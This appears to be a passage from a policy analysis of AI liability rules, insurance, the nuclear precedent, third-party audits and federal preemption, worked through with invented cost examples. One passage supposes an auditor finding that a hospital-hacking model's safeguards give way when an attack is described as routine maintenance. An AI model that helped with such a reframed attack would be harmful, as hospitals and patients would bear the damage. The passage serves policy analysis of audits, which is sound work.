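The last row is the strongest case for a compliance defense. If the regulator has chosen the right standard, a lawsuit can't improve on it and may only add legal bills. Ausness, in *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, lists specificity and uniformity among the advantages of regulation. A developer can follow one published standard more easily than it can predict what juries in fifty states will decide.

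But standards for AI are likely to fall behind the technology. A precaution that is high care this year may be medium care next year, and a company with a compliance defense would have little reason to update its precautions. The solvent developer also gains less from the defense than it might say in public. Kahn, a law professor, argued that studies overstate the cost of safety regulation because tort law would make companies take many of the same precautions anyway. In the example, the medium-care standard costs the solvent developer nothing, since it already spends more than the standard requires.

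### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

American courts usually treat a safety regulation as a minimum. Breaking it can be enough to prove negligence, while obeying it is only evidence that a company was careful. Federal law can override this rule, but three Supreme Court cases show that whether it does depends heavily on the details.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices so that they could introduce airbags gradually. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the lawsuit would interfere with that plan, even though Congress had written that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability.

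*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a full safety review, which took its staff about 1,200 hours on average. The Supreme Court held that the law on medical devices barred the patient's suit. It had earlier allowed suits over devices that the FDA had cleared through a review that took about 20 hours.

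A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court reached the opposite result for a drug. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea medicine and sued over the warning on the label. The FDA had approved the label, but the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The Court also noted that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, which is Shavell's argument from knowledge.

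The Court was interpreting different statutes in these cases, so they do not form a single policy. *Riegel* is the easiest to defend on Shavell's reasoning, because a thorough review is more likely to produce a standard that lawsuits can't improve on. No federal agency reviews AI models this way before release. If Congress creates such a review, it should say whether approval blocks lawsuits, since *Geier* shows that even a clause preserving liability may not settle the question. Congress could decide whether to block lawsuits separately from whether to displace state AI statutes.

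### Europe's one-way rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury or damage to private property can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but they must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

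The court must presume that the product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the company withholds relevant evidence. The company can rebut this presumption by proving that the product was not defective. Obeying the rules does not excuse the company unless doing so is what made the product defective.

This arrangement could make a weakly enforced rule effective. Suppose that a law requires high care but nobody inspects, so the rule alone changes nothing. Suppose also that victims of a solvent developer win only 40 percent of the time, because they can't see inside the model. Liability alone then leads to no care, as before. If breaking the rule raises the victims' chance of winning to 80 percent, the developer's expected costs become:

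- No care: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Medium care: 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- High care: 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

With both policies in place, the developer takes high care and expected harm falls from 10 to 1, although neither policy alone would have reduced it. The percentages are invented, and nobody can yet measure the directive's effect. Courts will have to decide whether the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as product safety rules of this kind.

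If the hospital-hacking model shut down a hospital, injured patients might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover lost income. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims for damages. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

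Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives as responses to the same gap: people harmed by AI rarely have the evidence to prove their case. Without the second directive, a hospital suing over lost income must rely on national law.

### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight

Some proposals use liability protection to persuade developers to accept oversight. Ball (2025) suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over what users do with their models, but not from civil rights or consumer protection law.

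Ball argues that government agencies are too slow to regulate AI well and that several competing private bodies could try different methods. Shielding developers from liability only when others misuse their models also has some appeal, because a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is more to blame than the developer. But many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI involve misuse, so even this limited protection would cover many of the most serious harms.

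The example suggests another problem with a voluntary scheme. Suppose all the accidents involve misuse and the private body requires high care. The solvent developer joins, because certification costs it 6 and staying out costs it 7. It was already taking high care, so safety doesn't improve, but victims lose their right to compensation. The poor developer stays out because its expected cost without the scheme is only 4. If the body requires only medium care, both developers join, which makes the poor one safer and the solvent one less safe.

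The scheme could do better than this if the solvent developer is unsure what courts expect and would otherwise take too little care. Certification might also give outsiders information about models that would otherwise come out only in lawsuits after a disaster. But the private bodies might compete by being lenient, as Bullock expected auditors in Illinois to do. Ball includes safeguards against this, but nobody has tried them on AI developers.

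California considered a similar exchange and seems to have dropped the liability part. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have given certified developers a defense against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much-changed version in September 2026. It takes effect on January 1 and sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organizations. The summary from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, lists rules on the organizations' expertise and independence but no protection from lawsuits.

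Without that protection, developers have less reason to join. They may still join to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can already use voluntary standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But following common practice is not a complete defense. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, even though most tugboats had none either.

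### Bills that would limit or extend developers' liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes their products make when used by a professional such as a doctor. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits. The doctor would remain liable and could use this information to choose a better product, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. But the bill requires only disclosure, not any particular level of care. If doctors could not tell a careful developer from a careless one, the solvent developer in the example might stop taking care.

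Most of the other proposals go the opposite way:

- **The AI LEAD Act** would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI products. A company that merely uses the product could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This partly answers the problem of developers that can't pay, because the victim could still pursue the hospital or business that used the product.
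- **Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft** includes strict liability and would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains.
- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft that Representative Trahan released in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so the two together would combine regulation with stronger liability.

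Strict liability removes the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues described, because a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, but it doesn't solve the problem of companies that can't pay.

Supporters of limits on liability worry that large verdicts would keep useful products off the market or drive out small developers. This would be a real harm, since people may also die because a medical model was never released. Opponents reply that a product may not be worth selling if its revenue can't cover compensation for the harm it causes. Neither side has much evidence from AI, because few AI cases have reached a verdict.

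Stan reported that the Senate's draft duty of care would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but the negotiators had published no text. If only the government can enforce the duty, it will work like a regulation. If victims can rely on it in court, it will strengthen liability, unless the bill also makes compliance a defense.

### Whether insurers can make up the difference

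Compulsory insurance is a common remedy for companies that can't pay damages. Suppose the poor developer must insure against the full $100 million, and the insurer can see how careful it is. A fair premium would be $10 million for no care, $5 million for medium care and $1 million for high care. With the cost of care added, the developer pays $10 million, $8 million or $7 million, so it chooses high care, as a solvent developer would.

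If the insurer can't tell how much care the developer takes, it has to charge the same premium regardless. The developer then saves nothing by taking care, so it takes none, and a solvent developer with the same policy would also stop. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to be less careful when someone else bears the loss. Making the developer pay the first part of any loss would give a solvent developer a reason to take care. In the example, however, that share would have to be at least $75 million before the developer chose high care, which is more than the poor developer has.

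Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can inspect customers, set conditions, pay for safety research and refuse coverage. They have done this well in some industries, but in others they have underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout concludes that insurers can contribute most when an accident would harm strangers rather than customers, because customers can already punish a careless company by leaving. Insurers can also correct for overconfident managers and competition that rewards speed. He finds these problems in frontier AI but doubts that an ordinary insurance market would solve them.

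Trout suggests requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialized insurer that the developers own together. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut and could afford real expertise. He would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

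The main difficulty in insuring against AI catastrophes is pricing, because insurers usually set premiums from past losses and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. An insurer could instead inspect each developer and rely on expert judgment, but it might then overlook the same risks the developers do.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power in the United States is subject to almost every kind of policy in this section. A plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and federal inspectors check it throughout its life. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires its owner to carry insurance and limits what the industry must pay for an accident.

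The insurance has two layers. Each site carries about $500 million of coverage from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the owner of every American reactor must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the layers provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Tran notes that governments often back private insurers for risks of this size.

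The second layer of insurance gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect and grade plants. The accident gave companies many other reasons to create it, and how much the insurance layer contributed is hard to measure. The arrangement resembles Trout's proposal for an insurer that AI developers would own together.

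Kierans and colleagues draw on this history to suggest that a federal body certify AI developers and that limits on liability could encourage developers to take part. They warn that such limits do not reduce the possible damage. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if poor security made it possible. Kierans and colleagues want the same principle to apply to AI companies whose models others misuse, which conflicts with Ball's proposal.

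A nuclear reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, and regulators have decades of operating records. An AI developer, by contrast, may release several models a year, and outsiders can copy some of them.

The limit on liability is also tied to the license. In the example, a $40 million cap would lead even a solvent developer to take no care unless a regulator required it. Nuclear inspectors can insist on precautions that capped liability would not make worthwhile. An AI law that copied the nuclear cap without the license and inspections would weaken the incentive to be careful and do nothing to make up for it.

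## Audits as information for regulators, insurers and courts

An insurer can reward a careful developer only if it can see how careful the developer is, and a court can judge a developer's precautions only if somebody recorded them. Audits can provide this information, but they rarely reduce risk by themselves. The risk falls only if someone responds by changing the model or the way people use it. Sometimes the developer did not know about a flaw and is glad to fix it, but otherwise another policy has to provide the reason to act.

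### One finding and its possible users

Suppose an auditor finds the hospital-hacking model's safeguards inadequate because the model helps with an attack if the user describes it as routine maintenance. Fixing the safeguards would cost $6 million. The effect of the finding depends on who sees it and what they can do with it.

A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, but only within its powers. In Illinois, if an audit finds weak safeguards, the attorney general may have no violation to penalize unless the developer's own safety framework promised better ones.

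An insurer could raise the developer's premium or refuse coverage until the developer made the repair, but only if the insurer saw the full audit report and the developer needed the insurance. A developer that is free to go without coverage can keep the report to itself.

A court usually gets involved only after an accident, but the prospect of a lawsuit can influence a developer earlier. Suppose an audit finds a flaw that would cost $6 million to repair. The flaw creates a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and victims would win 40 percent of the time without the audit report. The developer then expects to pay $4 million in damages, so it does not make the repair. If the report shows that the developer knew about the flaw, the victims' chance of winning might rise to 80 percent. This raises the expected payment to $8 million, so the developer makes the repair.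 Neither the audit nor liability would have led to the repair alone, so in this example they reinforce each other.

**A customer** could refuse to buy the model, or demand the repair before buying it. But customers normally see only a redacted report, and the hospitals that attackers target may not be customers of this developer.

If none of the four has to act, the developer decides for itself whether the repair is worth the money. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this objection to the FRONTIER Act in July. In the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he said the bill leaves companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it.

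### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The best evidence on using audits in enforcement comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Plants could shop around for a favorable report, even though the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some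 auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Companies went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
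- They paid the auditor from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 93 percent of them met the limit for airborne particles, but when the colleges took their own readings, 59 percent were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

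The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a better set of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants.

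Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity less than 10 percent of the time when a reading was below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent of the time when it was above ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for a slightly dirty one.

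This suggests, but does not prove, that accurate audits and serious penalties reinforce each other. The researchers randomized the audits but not the penalties, and the dirtiest plants also had the most room to improve. The average reduction also depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

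The experiment also cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Auditors in the new system reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

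In AI audit schemes, the company under audit hires the auditor, the same arrangement that caused the problem in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market without it. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few large developers that an auditor might lose much of its income if it lost one as a customer.

Rechecking would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where a college can take another sample from the same chimney. No instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, but a second team could still repeat some of the auditor's tests or confirm that the developer did what it promised in its framework. Random assignment would also need some adjustment, because an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

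### Why a company may prefer not to look

In the hospital example, the audit made the developer spend $6 million on a repair. Without the audit, it would have expected to pay only $4 million in damages. The repair benefited everyone else by removing $10 million of expected harm, but a developer with a choice would not have ordered the audit.

In the 1990s, the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, conducted an expensive review of its own operations and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered on its own.

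Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, used this case to introduce a model of why companies investigate too little. In the model, a company does not know what harm it is causing and can't fix anything until it pays for an investigation. The regulator is more likely to discover the harm if the company has investigated. Once the company knows about a harm, it will repair it whenever that is worthwhile for society if the fine satisfies:

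chance of detection after an investigation × fine = harm

But a fine set this way gives the company too little reason to investigate. Suppose a plant is doing $100,000 of harm. The cause is equally likely to be a leak that would cost $20,000 to repair or a design fault that would cost $200,000, which is more than the harm. An investigation costs $15,000. The regulator has a 50 percent chance of detecting the harm if the company has investigated and a 20 percent chance if it has not. The formula gives a fine of $200,000.

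Society should want the investigation. It costs $15,000, and half the time it leads to a repair that saves $80,000, for an expected gain of $40,000. The company's own expected costs look quite different (in thousands of dollars):

| Fine | If it investigates | If it does not | Does it investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for any harm | 15 + 10 + 50 = 75 | 40 | No |
| 200, but only for harm worth repairing | 15 + 10 = 25 | 20 | No |
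| 200 after an investigation, 500 without one | 15 + 10 + 50 = 75 | 100 | Yes |

In the top row, two things weaken the company's incentive to investigate. If it finds the design fault, it won't repair it, so the finding only increases its chance of a fine. If it finds the leak, the repair saves the company less than it saves society, because the company would probably have escaped the fine anyway. The middle row works like a negligence rule and removes only the first problem.

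The bottom row is Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution, in which a company that never looked for violations pays a higher fine. A company that did look avoids the higher fine even if it neither repairs nor reports what it found. Regulators can rarely see how hard a company has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using evidence that a regulator can observe: how the regulator detected the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it.

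A compulsory audit partly avoids the problem, because the developer can't refuse it. But the developer still decides how many of its own tests to run and how much to put in writing. Engineers who worry that a memo will appear in court may raise their doubts by phone, where neither the auditor nor a later investigator will find them. Nobody has measured how often this happens at AI companies.

### Should audits be confidential?

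One remedy is to keep audit findings out of court. By 2000, 21 US states had passed laws giving companies' environmental self-audits some form of this protection. Under these laws, an opponent in a lawsuit could neither demand the audit documents nor use them as evidence. Some states also offered immunity for violations that a company found and corrected.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a narrower policy in 1995. It waived the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if a company found the violation through regular audits, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that could cause serious harm.

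A state that makes audits confidential also needs higher fines to get companies to investigate, because secrecy lowers the chance that a violator gets caught. Suppose confidentiality kept the chance of detection in the example at 20 percent even after an investigation. With a fine of $200,000, the company would expect to pay $45,000 if it investigated ($15,000 + $10,000 + $20,000) and $40,000 if it did not, so it still would not investigate. If the state also raised the fine to $500,000, investigating would cost $75,000 and not investigating would cost $100,000, so the company would investigate.

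The evidence modestly favors these policies. The economist Sarah Stafford found in 2005 that the EPA's policy and the state audit policies seemed to have improved compliance at hazardous waste sites. Some states combined confidentiality with immunity, however, so her finding does not settle whether confidentiality itself helps. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico's study of the EPA policy, found that companies disclosed more violations, but that these were minor compared with the ones that ordinary inspections uncovered, so a regulator that relied on disclosures alone would miss the worst cases.

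Critics also object that protection can give companies less reason to fix problems. The legal scholar David Dana argued in 1996 that immunity for audited violations would make companies less careful to prevent and correct them. Confidentiality can also discourage repairs. If the hospital's patients could not use the audit report in court, their chance of winning would fall back to 40 percent and the developer would cancel the repair. A company might also hide embarrassing documents by calling them part of an audit.

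One compromise would be to show regulators all audit findings but keep those findings out of private lawsuits. Developers would risk less by being candid, and regulators could still use the information. But this would be a bad compromise if the regulator couldn't order repairs, because the courts would lose the evidence and no one else could act on it.

### Who picks the AI auditor, and who acts on the report

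The AI audit schemes differ most in what happens after a bad finding:

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | The attorney general can seek penalties if the developer broke the law |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | No clear duty to fix the problem |
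| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer; IVOs need a license | Presumably the developer | An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce; no stated duty to fix lesser problems |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Government | Depends on the full bill text | Officials can issue corrective orders |

Illinois's law comes closest to Gujarat's old system. It requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards. Bullock considers these requirements too vague to guarantee useful audits when no agency has explicit power to define them. The Illinois system is weaker than Gujarat's in one respect, because Gujarat's regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate.

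The Great American AI Act draft would add licenses and federal rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding sources. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, developers would undergo audits twice a year, and the auditors would get a liability shield.

Whether such a shield improves audits depends on whose lawsuits it blocks. Protecting auditors from developers who sue over unfavorable reports lets them be frank, but a shield that also blocks suits by people hurt after a careless audit removes one of the few penalties for carelessness. A federal shield would be safer if officials actually revoked the licenses of bad auditors.

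The draft's larger weakness is that a developer might be free to ignore its auditor's advice, even though the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, could penalize it for failing to retain an auditor or refusing the auditor timely access to records. Bullock thought CAISI might be able to close this gap with its own regulations, but that courts might not accept them, so he wanted Congress to give CAISI that power in the law.

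The July version of the FRONTIER Act separates the annual compliance audit from the IVO's continuous assessment of the largest developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the IVO could see unredacted records at any time and would be barred from materially misrepresenting anything in its reports. The IVO could subcontract specialized work but would remain responsible for the result. Developers that violated the audit or IVO rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

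The IVO must alert the Secretary within 72 hours only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A finding that precautions are inadequate triggers no comparable duty. The IVO, which the developer selects, would therefore decide whether a danger is "imminent", knowing that if it says so, its customer's product could be taken off the market. It could appear responsible by describing the danger as serious but not imminent, and nobody would be required to act.

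The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the IVO market and on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill and says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. ARI objects that the IVO market will take years to set up. Until it exists, an IVO requirement will produce little information.

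The November revision addresses the main weaknesses of the July version. It would guarantee assessors access, have the government assign them, and let officials order a developer to correct problems the assessors find. Trahan released an outline on November 19 and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported.

Having the government assign AI auditors copies one part of the Gujarat reform, but it might not be enough. Duflo and colleagues point out that random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and they argue that without rechecks, a company can still bribe whichever auditor it gets. Government assignment of AI auditors would work better with fixed fees and a second team to repeat some of the tests.

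Corrective orders should probably be paired with government assignment of auditors. In the earlier licensing example, auditors found 60 percent of the expected harm, and making developers fix all of it cut the remaining harm from 70 percent to 40 percent. But the orders would also give developers that choose their own auditors a stronger reason to pick lenient ones. If auditors found only 30 percent as a result, 70 percent would remain even after developers fixed everything found, as much as before the orders.

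A developer whose assessor is assigned can still avoid learning about flaws in its own system. The prospect of a corrective order discourages honest internal testing, because the assessor may read the results and officials may then demand a repair. Following Pfaff and Sanchirico, Congress could set a higher penalty for a dangerous flaw that the developer never tested for than for one it found and recorded.

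## Many similar rules from many governments, and preemption

One yearly audit of a frontier developer may well be worth its cost, but fifty slightly different audits for fifty states might not be, even if each state wrote a sensible law. Many people in Washington propose solving this with preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

### How sound rules add up to a bad result

The overlap between the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois has added little work for developers so far, because one published safety framework should mostly satisfy all three. Conflicting definitions and deadlines add more. After an attack, a developer's lawyers have to work out which states count it as an incident, and they need answers from the same engineers who are trying to stop the damage.

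Many of these costs are also fixed. A company pays roughly the same to have a lawyer read a new law whether it has 50 employees or 50,000, so each extra law costs small companies more relative to their size.

Governments have limited staff too. Suppose a state agency enforces rule A, which removes 40 percent of expected harm when the whole staff works on it. The legislature then adds rule B, which would remove 10 percent if fully staffed, but hires nobody. If the agency splits its staff evenly and each rule works half as well, A removes 20 percent and B removes 5 percent. Out of an original 100, the harm left is:

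100 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 76

Harm was 60 before the legislature added rule B, so adding B increased harm. With enough staff to enforce both rules fully, harm would have fallen to 54, the level expected if the rules act independently. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured how agencies move staff from old rules to new ones.

### What overloaded agencies stop doing

The clearest measurement comes from the US Acid Rain Program, a cap with tradable permits that Congress created in 1990 to reduce pollution from power plants. In *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024) studied what happened to plants the program did not cover. Its first phase began in 1995 and gave new work to only six of the EPA's ten regions, and the other four joined in 2000. This let the researchers compare 4,338 industrial sites in the two groups of regions from 1990 to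 2001. They left out inspections for the Acid Rain Program itself.

Before 1995, inspections followed similar trends in the six regions and the other four. By the program's third year, the chance of an EPA inspection had fallen by about 22.6 percent in the six regions relative to the other four. Staff numbers had not grown noticeably faster in the six regions, and state and local inspectors did not fill the gap. The EPA mainly cut visits to plants, which take the most time, and a slight increase in checks from the office did not make up for the lost visits. The difference disappeared around the time the second phase gave the other four regions the same work.

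Kaplaner and colleagues call this policy triage, after how doctors decide whom to treat first in an emergency. Their comparison covers only ten regions, but the statistical tests treat thousands of sites as separate evidence, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. It also measures inspections rather than pollution, so it can't show whether the neglected plants became dirtier or whether the new program was worth the neglect.

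The published version of the study, *Administrative Overload and Policy Triage* (2025), uses 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal to argue that triage is common elsewhere. One Italian official quoted in the earlier version put requests from the EU first, then those from the ministry, then those from the provinces, and left everything else for "when there is time".

Researchers disagree more about how much damage this does. *Conclusion* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025), the last chapter of a book on six countries, reports that the average number of environmental policies grew by 662 percent between 1976 and 2020, while the resources to carry them out stagnated at best. Yet it finds no obvious large-scale failure of government. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found that emissions per unit of output fell faster in countries with more climate policies. A 2021 study by Limberg and colleagues,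 cited by Kaplaner and colleagues, offers one way to reconcile these findings. It found that new environmental policies improved results only where administrative capacity also grew.

Knill and colleagues also doubt the schemes, adopted by eighteen democracies, that require the government to repeal an old rule for each new one. Usually, nobody outside the government enforces them, and American agencies got around theirs by combining several provisions into a single rule. Knill and colleagues would rather make the people who write rules responsible for carrying them out. In Denmark, for example, before policymakers adopt a new rule, they must assess whether the environmental agency can enforce it.

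AI agencies have fewer companies to watch than the EPA, but they also have few people who can judge a frontier model. In California, AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. If the office has nobody to read the reports, they will achieve little, and if it moves staff from other work to read them, that work will suffer.

Federal agencies could have the same problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write three sets of rules. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. That would help, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

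### The EU's overlapping digital laws

Europe has gone furthest in regulating the same AI products through several laws at once. The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned a study of the result, and Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, found overlaps with nearly every major digital law. These are some of the main ones:

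| EU law | What it covers | Overlap with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | Two impact assessments for the same system |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Two risk assessments for some very large platforms |
| NIS2 Directive | Security of important services | Two duties to report incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products | Two sets of security requirements |
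| Data Act | Data from connected products | Two authorities may request the same data under different limits on its use |

Suppose a public hospital wants to use an AI system to screen job applicants. It must first assess the risks to applicants' personal data under the GDPR and the risks to their fundamental rights under the AI Act. The two assessments differ in scope and procedure, and different authorities supervise them. If the vendor later updates the system substantially, the vendor must reassess it. Neither law makes clear whether the hospital must then redo its own two assessments, and the hospital may not be able to tell what changed.

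This is mostly duplication, which takes extra time, but companies can still obey both laws. Some overlaps are closer to a contradiction. The GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased, while the AI Act requires companies to keep logs so that officials can trace what a system did. If those logs contain an applicant's data, deleting it may destroy the evidence.

The Cyber Resilience Act shows how to reduce duplication without repealing anything. A product that meets its security requirements is presumed to meet the AI Act's as well, though Graux and colleagues warn that the two sets of requirements don't match completely. Similarly, they suggest letting work done for one of the two impact assessments count toward the other.

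Their study relies on legal analysis and published literature, so it shows where the laws overlap but not how much the overlaps cost. It concludes that the combined rules delay products and burden small European companies most, which is plausible but unproven. Graux and colleagues also accept that many of the duties are justified individually. Most of the examples concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and have little bearing on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

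### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify these laws. The EU Council gave final approval to the part on the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

So far it has mainly caused delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated this October, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk,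 were already in force.

Delaying the rules postpones both their burden and their protection, and the overlap will still be there when they start. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who supports those demands could make the same complaint about the delay.

The rest of the package covers data protection, online privacy and reports of cyber incidents. EU governments agreed on their position on October 21, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that negotiations with the Parliament would follow. The risk is that a change presented as simplification also removes a protection, because someone may rely on a rule that looks like a duplicate to a company's compliance staff. According to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus*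 (2026), the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the package would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the right to see their data to defend their rights as workers.

### What compliance costs

Published figures on the cost of AI rules are mostly projections. The Commission estimates that certain high-risk systems will each cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Supporters said the whole omnibus would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Nobody seems to have published measured costs for companies under the AI Act or the American frontier laws.

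The higher estimate of €40,400 is about 4 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns €1 million, and less than 0.01 percent for a company that earns €500 million. Most of the heavier duties in the American state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even if these duties cost such a company $10 million a year, an invented and probably high figure, they would take up less than 2 percent of its revenue.

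The burden could become serious if many more states passed laws that did not recognize one another's. If each of the 50 states required its own $2 million audit every year, a company would pay $100 million a year. That would add about 3 percent to the AI budget of a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years. For a company at the bottom of the middle tier, which starts at $1 billion, it would add about 30 percent. The cost argument for preemption is therefore weak against the three existing laws but could become strong later, though less so if states accepted one another's audits.

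### Floor and ceiling preemption

Under floor preemption, federal law displaces only weaker state rules, so a state may demand more, while ceiling preemption displaces stricter state rules as well. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. With a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would override California's 15-day one. With a ceiling, the deadline would be seven days everywhere.

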